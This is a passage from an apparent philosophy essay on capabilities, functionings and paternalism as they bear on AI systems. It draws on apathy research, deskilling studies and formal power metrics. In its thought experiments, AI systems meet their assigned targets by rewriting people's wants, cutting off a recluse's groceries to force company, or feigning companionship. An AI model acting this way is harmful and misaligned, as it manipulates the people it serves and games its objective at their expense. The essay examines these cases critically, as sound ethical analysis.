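In this formula *I*(*a*; *s*′) is the mutual information between her action *a* and the next state *s*′, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. With eight actions that reliably lead to eight different outcomes, the maximum is 3 bits, which she would reach by picking each action equally often. This maximum doesn't depend on how she actually chooses, so it is 3 bits even though the woman never picks any of the eight. Channel capacity is also calculated as if she would make perfect use of her actions. If she would abandon half of what she started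 because of something in her and not in the world, her empowerment would still be 3 bits.

| The woman's situation | Heitzig and Potham's power (ζ = 2) | Klyubin's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pursuits open, interest intact | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Interest in all eight removed | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Interest removed and follow-through halved | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| One fixed pursuit results whatever she does | 0 bits | 0 bits |
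| Chance picks one of the eight whatever she does | −3 bits | 0 bits |

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the robot learns what she actually wants and replaces the plain sum with an average over goals, weighted by how likely she is to have each one. This would probably make matters worse here. Suppose the woman still has her interests but succeeds only half the time. The average of *C*² is then 0.25, which is −2 bits. If the robot removes her interests, all the weight moves to the one thing she still wants, a quiet day at home, which she is certain to get. The average rises to 1, which is 0 bits, so she gains two bits of power by ceasing to want anything difficult. Sen's contented poor man would score well for the same reason. Weighting by her old goals would avoid this result, but someone would then have to justify preferring them to her current ones. Ignoring actual goals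 at least gives a robot no reason to make people powerful by making them easy to satisfy.

The full objective also adds up power across people and over time, which affects how a robot would treat choices that risk disabling someone later. It still does not account for a person's missing aims, because all of it is calculated from *C*.

The woman's measured power depends on how the robot models a person who has a goal. If it predicted that she would sit still whatever goal she had, *C* would be 0 for all eight. The only goal she could attain would be the idle life, and her power would be 0 bits. So the metric could reflect her condition if the robot classed it as a failure to act on goals rather than a failure to have them. Some brain injuries make that distinction hard to draw.

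### People and animals that stop choosing

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can leave a person in a state much like the woman's. Neurologists call it auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. The damage is usually on both sides of the brain. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes patients who rarely move or speak spontaneously, show almost no initiative, report that their minds are empty and lose interest in activities that once motivated them. Patients tend to stay quietly in one place or position all day, according to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*. They do act when someone prompts them, and the deficit partly disappears for a while, but it returns when the prompting stops. Long-term studies have found little recovery of self-initiated action.

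*Disconnecting Force from Money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested what these patients had lost. It compared thirteen patients who had auto-activation deficit after damage to both sides of the brain with thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the sum of money at stake varied, and participants won more of it the harder they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin conductance responded to the money in the same way, but they did not squeeze harder when there was more money to win.

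These patients could still squeeze and apparently still responded emotionally to a reward, but wanting a reward no longer led them to act for it unprompted. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports an explanation by Levy and Dubois that agrees with this. They propose that the disorder leaves emotional processing intact but weakens the association between a reward and the behavior that would obtain it. The patients seem to have lost motive and kept ability, if motive means what gets a person moving and not just what she would like.

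The experiment also shows a problem with *C*, which depends on what counts as pursuing a goal. If it means carrying out an instruction, the patients would do well and *C* would be high, but if it means acting to get something they would like to have, *C* would be low, even though their physical ability is the same. A robot could justify using either value, and the description of the goal wouldn't settle which to use.

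*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that some patients have the behavioral disorder without cognitive problems, but many also have trouble with planning and control. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a patient whose stroke affected the thalamus on both sides and the right putamen, part of the basal ganglia. The patient had auto-activation deficits and executive problems, and also confabulated (produced false memories without intending to deceive). Such a patient has lost some ability as well as motive, so restoring the motive would not be enough.

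Frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative brain disease, provides a case much like the eight-option example. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes patients observed in a room stocked with each person's favorite food, drinks, magazines and music. The researchers hoped these familiar things would draw the patients in, but they did not, and the patients explored less of their own accord. The researchers consider whether the patients no longer valued these things or could not turn the value into action. Someone watching a patient ignore her favorite music could not tell which was true, and an official who knew only that she had the music would know even less.

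Animal experiments allow more control. In 1995, Zhou and Palmiter reported breeding mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. The mice seemed normal at birth, but a few weeks later they became very inactive and stopped eating. Without treatment, they starved even though food was available. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, they became active and ate more than ordinary mice. With continued injections, they grew almost normally.

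The speed of the recovery shows that the mice still had the neural circuits for feeding. Cannon and Palmiter found in 2003 that dopamine-deficient mice also preferred sweetened water to plain water, so they still liked some things more than others. But they moved very little in general, not only towards food, so the experiment does not isolate a loss of motive. Untreated mice had lost both the drive to seek food and much of their practical ability to get it. The conditional analysis is hard to apply to them because it is unclear what it would mean for such a mouse to try.

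In a different kind of experiment, the animal stays energetic but can get something it wants more than food. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a limited session each day with two levers, one that delivered food and one that sent a current through an electrode in the brain. The rats had already learned to press for food, and the session was their chance to get it. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session stimulating themselves that they starved.

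These rats could still feed themselves, and unlike the dopamine-deficient mice, they had plenty of motivation. But nearly all of it went toward one reward, so they kept pressing the lever for stimulation instead of getting food. If we count food and stimulation as two goals that a rat could attain for certain, its power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit until the rat becomes too weak to press a lever.

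Portenoy and colleagues described a similar case in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986). Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus to relieve her chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make the current stronger.

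Her abilities were intact, and her other motives were partly intact too. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, although she would soon demand it back. She could evidently still see what she was losing to the stimulation and want it to stop, even if she could not act on that wish for long. Her condition corresponds to the form of wireheading in which a new pleasure crowds out a person's other motives. Her family knew something was wrong without a theory of capability, because she told them. The woman in the eight-option example no longer has any wish to stop, and she would tell her family that she was fine if they asked.

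## The case for securing achieved functionings, and what it permits

Her family would do better to watch what she does. An official who recorded *b* would see every entry fall to zero within weeks, without needing a theory of her motives or having to ask her anything. That is a practical reason for policy to target achieved functionings. Some philosophers also think they are the right target in principle, or at least part of it.

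### Benefits that people receive without acting

In *Equality of What?*, Cohen responds to Sen by asking in what respect a just society should make people equal. He considers utility, resources and the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", such as rights and income, which are useful whatever a person's plans. Cohen agrees with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, which is different from both the goods and the satisfaction they bring. But the word "capability" covers only what people are able to do with goods. A baby gets nourishment and health from milk without exercising any capability. The benefit isn't just pleasure, since we would want the baby to have the milk even if it didn't enjoy it. Adults benefit in the same passive way from sunlight, a nutrient drip or living in a place without malaria. Begon (2015) sets out Cohen's argument in detail in *Athletic Policy, Passive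 Well-Being*.

Cohen calls everything that goods do for people "midfare". It includes opportunities, functionings that people achieve by acting, and functionings that they receive without taking part. He values freedom, but he thinks Sen leaves out the passive benefits. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains the charge of athleticism as the objection that, if we take Sen at his word, a life is valuable only so far as the person actively chooses most facets of it. On that view, a woman who is healthy because her town drained a swamp before she was born would be no better off for it, which is absurd.

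Sen answered that "athleticism was never intended". He said that active choice is one part of living freely, and that a person's freedom can also grow when something she values happens without her doing anything. Begon sides with Cohen here. Draining the swamp is good for the woman, but it is odd to call it an exercise of her freedom, or even an increase in it, when she had no say. Sen's reply avoids the absurd view of wellbeing by adopting a rather weak idea of freedom.

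Cohen wants governments to consider functionings as well as capabilities. Begon says that Henry Richardson and Richard Arneson would have them consider functionings instead of capabilities. Richardson writes that "what matters, normatively, is whether individuals are living well", not just whether they can. Begon says Arneson's later account of wellbeing doesn't depend on people's preferences, so some things are good for a person whatever she thinks of them. Suppose a town can spend the same money either on a swimming pool that a thousand people could use but nobody will, or on clean water that will improve the health of a hundred. A count of capabilities might favor the pool, but someone who cares how lives actually go would choose the water, which seems the better choice.

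This view also has the most direct implication for the woman in the eight-option example. If teaching and singing were good for her, her life has got worse even though she is content, and we can conclude this without knowing why she stopped. But the same reasoning implies that her retired neighbour's life has got worse too. A follower of Arneson could accept this and still leave the neighbour alone, but would need a reason other than the neighbour's wellbeing.

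### What *Q* leaves out

The economist Marc Fleurbaey makes a different case. In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), he questions whether the capability approach contains at least as much information as one based on functionings. People often call the capability approach more comprehensive on this ground, and because it takes account of freedom. The notation shows the problem, because *Q* doesn't mark which of its lives the person is leading. An official who had only the *Q* of everyone in a village could not tell who was teaching and who was starving by choice.

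Fleurbaey argues that both freedom and comprehensive information favor refined functionings, the pair (*b*, *Q*). The pair includes *Q*, but *b* can't be worked out from *Q* alone. Both *Q* and the pair distinguish the religious faster from the starving woman. Unlike *Q*, the pair also distinguishes two people who have the same set but live differently, and it changes when the woman in the example stops teaching and singing.

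This seems a decisive argument for recording functionings, but a weaker one for trying to raise them, because an official could record the pair and still act only when *Q* shrinks. Justifying a target for functionings requires separate reasons to think that achievements matter in judging a society, such as those Fleurbaey offers.

### Control as the aim of policy

In her reply to Cohen, Begon grants nearly everything he says about wellbeing, including that people benefit from things they had no part in bringing about. But, as in her reply to Arneson, she separates just policy from the pursuit of wellbeing, so capabilities can be the right thing for a government to distribute even if wellbeing consists of something else. We can be glad when the world happens to match our wishes and still object when a government makes it match without consulting us. On Begon's view, a government that acts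 for the good of the majority without asking anyone insults all its citizens, including those who would have voted for the policy.

Begon takes freedom to mean control, which requires that a person's preferences settle the outcome, whatever those preferences are, without depending on anyone's favor. Sen thinks a disabled woman who can go out because volunteers always help her has the same capability as one whose helpers must obey her. Begon thinks the woman with volunteers lacks control, because their goodwill may run out. People whose hospitals depend on a benevolent dictator are in the same position, and so presumably are people whose health depends on the discretion of an AI system.

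No individual can control whether a town has malaria without taking that control away from everyone else. Begon proposes that the people affected decide together, with equal votes, while each keeps control over the central parts of their own life. A majority may therefore impose a vaccine against a serious disease if the vaccine has no side effects, but probably not one that makes half of those who take it infertile. Begon can also support removing malaria without calling this a capability, since healthy people can do more.

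Begon's reply shows that capability theorists can accept Cohen's examples and still make capabilities their target. She does not try to persuade anyone who cares little about autonomy, and her reply would probably not persuade Arneson. It also leaves the official with nothing to do about the woman. Begon, following Feinberg, does require people to choose without coercion, in a clear emotional state, knowing the relevant facts, reasoning soundly and thinking carefully. The woman's refusal to sing could meet all of these conditions, because they apply to her decision and not to the wants behind it, which the AI system changed.

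### Counting the lives that a functioning target rules out

Suppose a government responds to the drop in *b* by requiring everyone to follow at least one of the eight pursuits. This rules out only one of the 93 lives, the row of zeros, which is the life the woman now leads and the one her neighbour chose.

Requirements for particular functionings rule out far more. If the government decides that taking part in politics is a valuable functioning and requires a seat on the town council, only 29 lives remain: the council alone, the council with one of the other seven pursuits, and the council with two of them (1 + 7 + 21). If it requires two particular pursuits, seven lives remain, and if it requires three, one remains. The woman's old life of teaching and singing, before any machine was used on her, would have failed the council requirement.

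A functioning target also overlooks changes that don't affect the totals. If the AI system had replaced her love of teaching and singing with a love of chess and running, she would still have two pursuits. An official who counted her pursuits would see nothing unusual. If he tracked each one separately, he would see two stop and two start, just as he would if she had taken up new hobbies on her own.

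### A formal account of helping and overstepping

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's notation to say when an AI system benefits a person and when it wrongs her. In their version, *Q* also depends on the norms and infrastructure of her society.

They then represent two things to which everyone is entitled. One is a decent minimum. A function *r* scores each life by the access it gives to basic capabilities, for which London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten, and a list of thresholds θ (theta) sets the lowest acceptable score on each. The lives that meet every threshold form a smaller set:

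*Q*\* = { *b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ θ on every capability }

Everyone is entitled to a *Q*\* with at least one life in it. An action that empties it is a serious wrong.

The other entitlement is to pursue a life plan of one's own. A function *v* gives each life a separate score for each of the person's considered goals, because she may refuse to weigh her family against her career on a single scale. One life beats another if it is at least as good for all her goals and better for at least one. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of lives in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats. An action that changes *Q* to *Q*′ is permissible only if, for every life in *M*(*Q*, *v*), *Q*′ contains one that is at least as good for all her goals.

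These conditions concern what is open to a person before she chooses, and London and Heidari say their criteria do not apply to the life she then realizes. They expect some people to choose to live below a threshold, in which case *M* contains lives that are not in *Q*\*. For example, someone might give up leisure to work longer hours than society requires because the job is fulfilling. London and Heidari treat this as the person's own idea of a good life, provided she could have taken the time off. They would let society consider banning something as dangerous as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, but only if the ban met the conditions for justified paternalism.

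They explain those conditions with a case adapted from Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. She is justified because she knows what he would choose given his own values, he is unaware of a fact that would change his choice, she has no time to tell him, and a tug on the hand is a small burden compared with a journey in the wrong direction. Stopping the whole train would be disproportionate.

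Unjustified paternalism occurs when a helper replaces *Q* with a set *Q*′ that the helper thinks best for the person, without meeting these conditions. In London and Heidari's example, a relative installs a monitoring system for safety in the home of an older person who cares more about privacy.

### The recluse

Suppose a man lives alone in a cottage and studies mosses. Old friends would gladly visit, and the village has a lively pub, but he has tried company and prefers to do without it. An AI system has instructions to keep everyone's level of friendship at 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. He could lead any of three lives. The table shows how each scores for friendship and for the two things he cares about.

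| Life | Friendship | Solitude | Study of mosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A visitor every week | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Evenings at the pub | 8 | 2 | 4 |

If we consider only the friendship threshold, *Q*\* contains the life with a visitor and the life with evenings at the pub. *M* contains only the life alone, which is better than the others on both of his goals. He is able to reach the threshold, which is the minimum that society owes him, but he prefers to live below it, so London and Heidari would leave him as he is. The AI system cannot leave him as he is, because its instructions concern his actual level of friendship, which is 0.

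It could begin with offers, such as telling him that an old friend is in the area or introducing him to someone else who studies mosses. He can refuse, so on Claassen's definition this isn't paternalism. But if he refuses, he is still at 0.

The system could then make solitude impossible by no longer delivering his groceries. He would have to rely on a weekly visitor or eat at the pub, and *Q*′ would contain only those two lives. *Q*\* would not change, so he would still have his minimum. But by his own values, neither life is as good as living alone, so the action fails London and Heidari's condition on life plans. It is not justified paternalism either, because he knows everything relevant and the system had plenty of time to talk to him. This is hard paternalism towards a competent adult who is harming nobody, and the system would be following its instructions correctly.

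It might not even produce friendship. A man who puts up with a visitor in order to eat has company, which a crude measure might count as friendship. The system might also meet such a measure by keeping him company itself. London and Heidari note that certain language models can already encourage users to think the models have feelings, and class this as a form of deception. The designers could tighten the measure to count only people he cares about and wants to see. This would describe friendship more accurately but also give the system a reason to change what he wants.

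### Raising functionings by installing motives

So the system makes him want company. He telephones his friends, walks to the pub most evenings and enjoys himself. His level of friendship rises to 8 without anyone removing an option or forcing him to go out. If asked, he would say he was glad of the change.

London and Heidari's two conditions do not rule this out, because they concern changes to a person's options, and his have not changed. *Q*′ is the same set as *Q*, so he still has his minimum and can still choose the life alone. London and Heidari also define an interaction as a change to a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions, and *v* is not one of these. They say that they treat *v* as fixed for now and leave changes in values to later work.

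Their account of domination comes closer to explaining what is wrong. One agent dominates another if it has enough power over his information, his circumstances or anything else that shapes his choices that it can make him choose a certain life whether or not that life serves his values. The AI system has that power over the recluse. The life he now chooses serves his old values badly but is the best one he has by his new values, so whether he counts as dominated depends on which values we use.

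The system has treated the recluse much as the other system treated the woman. Each had to raise a number, and the easiest way was to change what someone wanted. One difference is that the recluse's happiness still depends on how his life goes, because he would now be hurt if his friends stopped calling. His new life may also be better than his old one, and someone with Arneson's view of wellbeing could well think it is. But nobody consulted him before changing what he wanted, and he no longer has the preferences that would have led him to object.

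The same method would hide what happened to the woman. A system responsible for her functionings could install interests in chess and running, and her row would again contain two 1s. The system would have no reason to restore teaching and singing instead, unless that were easier.

Begon points out that better brainwashing techniques would undermine Olsaretti's case for freedom in the same way. Olsaretti had answered a related objection by saying that we lack the information to tell when force would produce lasting endorsement. Begon replies that our not yet knowing how to be effective paternalists is scant protection, and we would lose that protection if a system could rewrite the recluse's wishes.

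### Possible repairs

Refined functionings seem to offer the recluse some protection, because they distinguish solitude with friends nearby from isolation, and a target could accept the former. Robeyns describes a version that Fleurbaey proposed in 2002, which counts choosing as a functioning. The recluse chooses when he turns down the pub, so he would score well without changing how he lives.

But the woman also turns down the choir when her friend suggests it. She and her neighbour have the same *b* and the same *Q*, so any rule that uses only *b* and *Q* either overlooks the woman or troubles the neighbour. A record of past functionings wouldn't distinguish them, because the neighbour's row also fell to zeros when she retired. An official would have to know how each of them came to want a quiet life to say that the neighbour exercised choice and the woman did not. Counting choice also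 wouldn't protect the recluse from having his wishes rewritten, since afterwards he chooses the pub every evening with the other two lives still open to him.

Cohen's own proposal is more promising on this point. He would equalize access to advantage, which means that nobody should lack something urgently desirable through no fault of his own. This at least takes account of how a person came to lack something, so it distinguishes the woman, who lost her pursuits through no fault of her own, from the neighbour, who gave hers up herself. But chess and choir practice may not be urgently desirable, and the woman would say that she lacks nothing. The proposal is also little help with the rewritten recluse, who has gained a functioning.

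A system with a threshold can stop once the recluse reaches 3, whereas one that maximized friendship would keep going. A government could also set thresholds only for things that nearly everyone wants, such as adequate food, to override fewer people's wishes. But the woman, her neighbour and the recluse are all at zero on the relevant measure, so no threshold can distinguish the one who needs help from the other two.

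London and Heidari let thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, so that they do not require the impossible of someone with a profound disability. A designer might extend this to temperament and set the recluse's friendship threshold at 0. The system would then have no reason to send him unwanted visitors. But a system that could alter temperaments could also turn lonely people into recluses and meet their lower thresholds without finding them any friends.

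A ban on altering motives would be more direct. In London and Heidari's terms, it would add a condition that *v* must stay the same, which would rule out what happened to both the recluse and the woman. But the ban is much too broad. A teacher who brings a pupil to love chess changes what the pupil values, and so does a friend who talks a man out of a grudge. The ban would even forbid anyone to restore the woman's old interests, making the damage permanent. A workable version would have to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing what people want, and a record of functionings contains no information that would let us do this.

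Even a perfect ban on changing the recluse's motives would leave him exposed to ordinary pressure. A system that must still raise his level of friendship will go back to stopping his groceries. If its designers forbid that too, it can only inform him and invite him. If he keeps refusing, it must accept that his level stays at 0. That 0 would still be a good reason for someone to visit him and check that he is all right.

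## When securing a capability requires people to function

A government that leaves the recluse alone will still send six-year-olds to school, whether or not they want to go. Compulsory schooling makes children read and count, rather than just giving them the chance to. Nussbaum approves of this and admits several exceptions to her own rule in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She would require some functionings of children because, without practice, they would grow up lacking the matching capabilities. She would also let a government promote some functionings in adults, such as health and safety. The more a person's other capabilities depend on a functioning, the stronger she thinks the case for promoting it.

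Capability theorists usually answer the charge of paternalism by saying that they promote functionings only in exceptional cases. Claassen tests that answer against Nussbaum's statements. He finds five categories of cases in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings, and argues that some of these categories may grow until they are no longer exceptions.

### Claassen's five categories

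Some people cannot make voluntary choices. If a nurse only put dinner in front of a man with advanced dementia, he might starve with the food in reach, so she feeds him. This is soft paternalism, since she overrides no voluntary choice.

Training is another reason to require a functioning. Nobody learns to read without reading, so a school that wants children to be able to read has to make them read. This too is soft paternalism with young children, but it is hard paternalism with competent adults. Suppose a seaside town made every resident swim fifty metres once a year so that they could still save themselves if they fell off the pier. A resident who understood the risk and hated swimming would have a fair complaint.

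A functioning can also support other capabilities. A motorcyclist with a serious head injury may lose the ability to work, travel and follow a conversation, so a helmet law protects these capabilities as well as his head. If he knows the risk and still prefers to ride without a helmet, the law is hard paternalism towards him.

The category of surrender covers people who lose a capability altogether, rather than just not using it. A religious faster can still choose to eat tomorrow, but a man who sells himself into slavery can't later choose to be free. A government can secure his capability for freedom only by requiring the functioning, which means making him go on living as a free man. Cancelling the contract is soft paternalism if someone tricked him into signing it, because his surrender is then involuntary, and hard paternalism if he knew what he was signing.

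Finally, some capabilities exist only while enough people take part in a shared practice. For example, a country might make voting compulsory to keep elections meaningful. Compulsory voting is mostly not paternalism, because each voter protects everyone else's capability. But it also protects the reluctant voter's own political power, and to that extent it is hard paternalism.

### Why the exceptions spread

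Claassen thinks that training, support and participation all tend to expand across the list of capabilities. The other two categories have firmer boundaries. The category for people who cannot choose excludes competent adults, and surrender applies only when someone is about to lose a capability.

Many abilities gained through training fade without use, in adults as well as children. Take the woman in the eight-option example before any machine changed her, when she had time for three pursuits at once. Suppose a government wanted to preserve her choice among all eight pursuits by making practice compulsory, and each ability could survive two seasons without practice but not three. She would have to return to each pursuit at least once every three seasons. With three places to fill each season, she would have nine in that time, and compulsory practice would take eight of them, leaving her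 only one to fill as she chose.

If a government may require whatever supports another capability, it can justify requiring a great deal. Health supports nearly everything on Nussbaum's list, so the government would have a reason to require exercise. Friendship is good for health, play is good for friendship, and people need free time to play. A determined official could find some link between any two items. The same problem arises if a government may require people to take part in an activity when others' capabilities depend on it, because few pursuits are solitary. If it has a claim on the woman's Thursday evenings because the choir needs altos, it also has a claim on her Tuesdays because the chess club needs opponents.

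Claassen names three further issues that affect how much functioning is required. One is how high a theory sets its thresholds. If the woman only needs to be able to take up a pursuit again with some effort, each ability might survive five seasons of neglect. She would then practise each one every sixth season, which would fill 8 of 18 places and leave her 10. Another is how many capabilities the theory lists as basic. If only three of her eight pursuits counted, even the stricter schedule would fill just three of nine places.

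The remaining issue is how a theory treats people who lose a capability through their own choices. A government that must restore every lost capability, whatever the cause, has a strong reason to prevent the loss. A government that may hold people responsible can let a man forget his Portuguese and tell him that this was his decision. That seems fine, but it is much harsher to say the same to a motorcyclist who can no longer speak after crashing without a helmet. The government could let people ride without helmets and still pay for their treatment, but taxpayers would then have their own reason to want a helmet law, and a law made for the taxpayers' sake is not paternalist.

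Low thresholds and short lists reduce paternalism partly because they entitle people to less.

### From encouragement to coercion

A government can also promote a functioning without compelling anyone. It can publish information, invite people to a class or pay part of the cost. It can enrol them automatically and let them leave with one phone call, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge. More forcefully, it can tax the alternatives or make a benefit depend on taking part. The most forceful measures are fines and prison sentences.

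Offers that people can refuse are not paternalist by Claassen's definition, but defaults and taxes are harder to classify. So how paternalist a capability theory is depends on the means it allows as well as the functionings it promotes. A theory could promote exercise, reading and voting for everyone and still be fairly harmless if it allowed only invitations.

Incentives work less well for people who have lost their motives. A subsidy for choir membership appeals to someone who would like to sing but is short of money. The AI system removed the woman's interest in singing, so the subsidy does nothing for her. Patients with auto-activation deficit followed instructions but did not try harder for more money. For people like them, a prompt from a relative may do more than a generous payment. An official who assumed that stronger incentives always work better would spend a lot of money and wrongly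 conclude that only force would work.

### Where wireheading belongs

The AI system's treatment of the woman was an involuntary surrender if it took a capability from her. If she would still sing at an old friend's funeral, she has kept the capability, so the treatment was not an involuntary surrender.

Stopping the system in advance would be no more paternalistic than a law against assault. Reversing the change afterwards is harder to classify, because she says she is content and would rather be left alone. People who focus on the original loss, which she never chose, will call the reversal soft paternalism, while those who focus on her present refusal, which is calm and well informed, will call it hard. On either view, the category of surrender supports only giving the capability back. Once she could care about singing again, nobody would have grounds for making her sing, and she could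 retire the next day, like her neighbour.

If she had asked for the procedure, it would be voluntary surrender, and preventing it would be hard paternalism. A government that refuses to enforce slavery contracts could refuse to carry out her request on the similar ground that she would lose the ability to reconsider. It could also use milder means, such as requiring a waiting period or a reversible procedure. The strength of the comparison with slavery depends on what she can still do afterward. If she gives up eight interests but can still form new ones, her choice is more like retiring than selling herself into slavery.

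The same condition could also develop gradually, with no procedure and no request. Suppose an AI assistant plans the woman's lessons, answers her grandchildren's questions and sings any part she wants to hear. Over several years she does less, and then finds that she wants to do less. This case belongs under training, and it would give a government a reason to keep her practising while she still can. Compelling a competent adult to practise would be hard paternalism, and it would affect many more people than a rule about wireheading, since everyone lets some pursuits go. A government would need good evidence that disuse does this kind of damage.

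### Evidence from doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The date of a patient's examination then determined whether the doctor used the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

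Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

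If the doctors did get worse, disuse is an odd explanation, because they had decades of experience and were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who come to rely on such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. That sounds more like a change of motive than a loss of skill. Such a decline would also be a problem for the training category, because the obvious remedy there is regular unaided practice, which these doctors were already getting.

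The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Doctors using the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original unaided rate. That difference could be chance, but if it isn't, either the doctors had got worse even with help or the patients had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, stayed almost the same.

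In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urges caution before concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

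| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which patients they saw. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore seems unlikely, although the two studies used different measures and a smaller loss remains possible.

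Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, a doctor's ability survives a period of reliance, and the right response might be an occasional break from the software instead of a permanent schedule of practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with such software performed better in their later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

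A hospital that did require unaided practice would mostly be protecting patients, so the requirement would not be paternalist even if the doctors resented it. That justification would not extend to requiring the woman to practise her Portuguese, because nobody else's health depends on whether she can still speak it.

### Evidence from programmers learning with AI

The case for training looks stronger when people are first acquiring an ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library works.

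According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the fellowship behind the study, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The difference was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the others, and had to work out what had gone wrong. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it.

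Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
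| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better scores may reflect better or more curious programmers. Still, participants who kept trying to understand the library scored about as well as those who had no assistant. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. So a rule that made learners avoid AI or type out code by hand would miss what seems to matter, which is whether they think about the work. That depends partly on motive and is hard for a teacher to compel. Some participants later said they had felt lazy and wished they had paid more attention, so they might well have welcomed a nudge.

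The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how people gain a skill, so it provides little evidence about whether competent adults lose one. It supports requiring effort from students far more than requiring practice from a woman who has taught and sung for years. Neither the experiment nor the colonoscopy studies examined what happens to a person's interests when an AI system takes over her pursuits for a decade. For now, it is a guess that compulsory practice would protect adults from slowly losing interest in life.

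### A machine that aims only at capabilities

An AI system could be paternalistic without aiming at any functioning. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system built to increase human power, as they measure it, would withhold the means of self-harm from people who are likely to use them. Having the means gives a person more power now, but using them could leave her with much less later. The system would therefore supply them only if it estimated that she was very unlikely to harm herself.

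They offer this as a hypothesis without a formal analysis, but a small example with their formula shows how strict the system might be. The formula has settings for how strongly the system avoids inequality between people, bad periods in a life, and uncertainty. If all three are set to 1 and there is only one person, whose options are all certain to succeed, the system tries to minimize the expected value of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of goals she can attain.

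Suppose the woman has her original eight pursuits and asks for a rope so that she can take up climbing. The rope would give her nine, but with probability *q* she will have an accident that leaves her with only one. Looking at the period after any accident, the system supplies the rope only if

(1 − *q*) × 1/9 + *q* × 1 < 1/8

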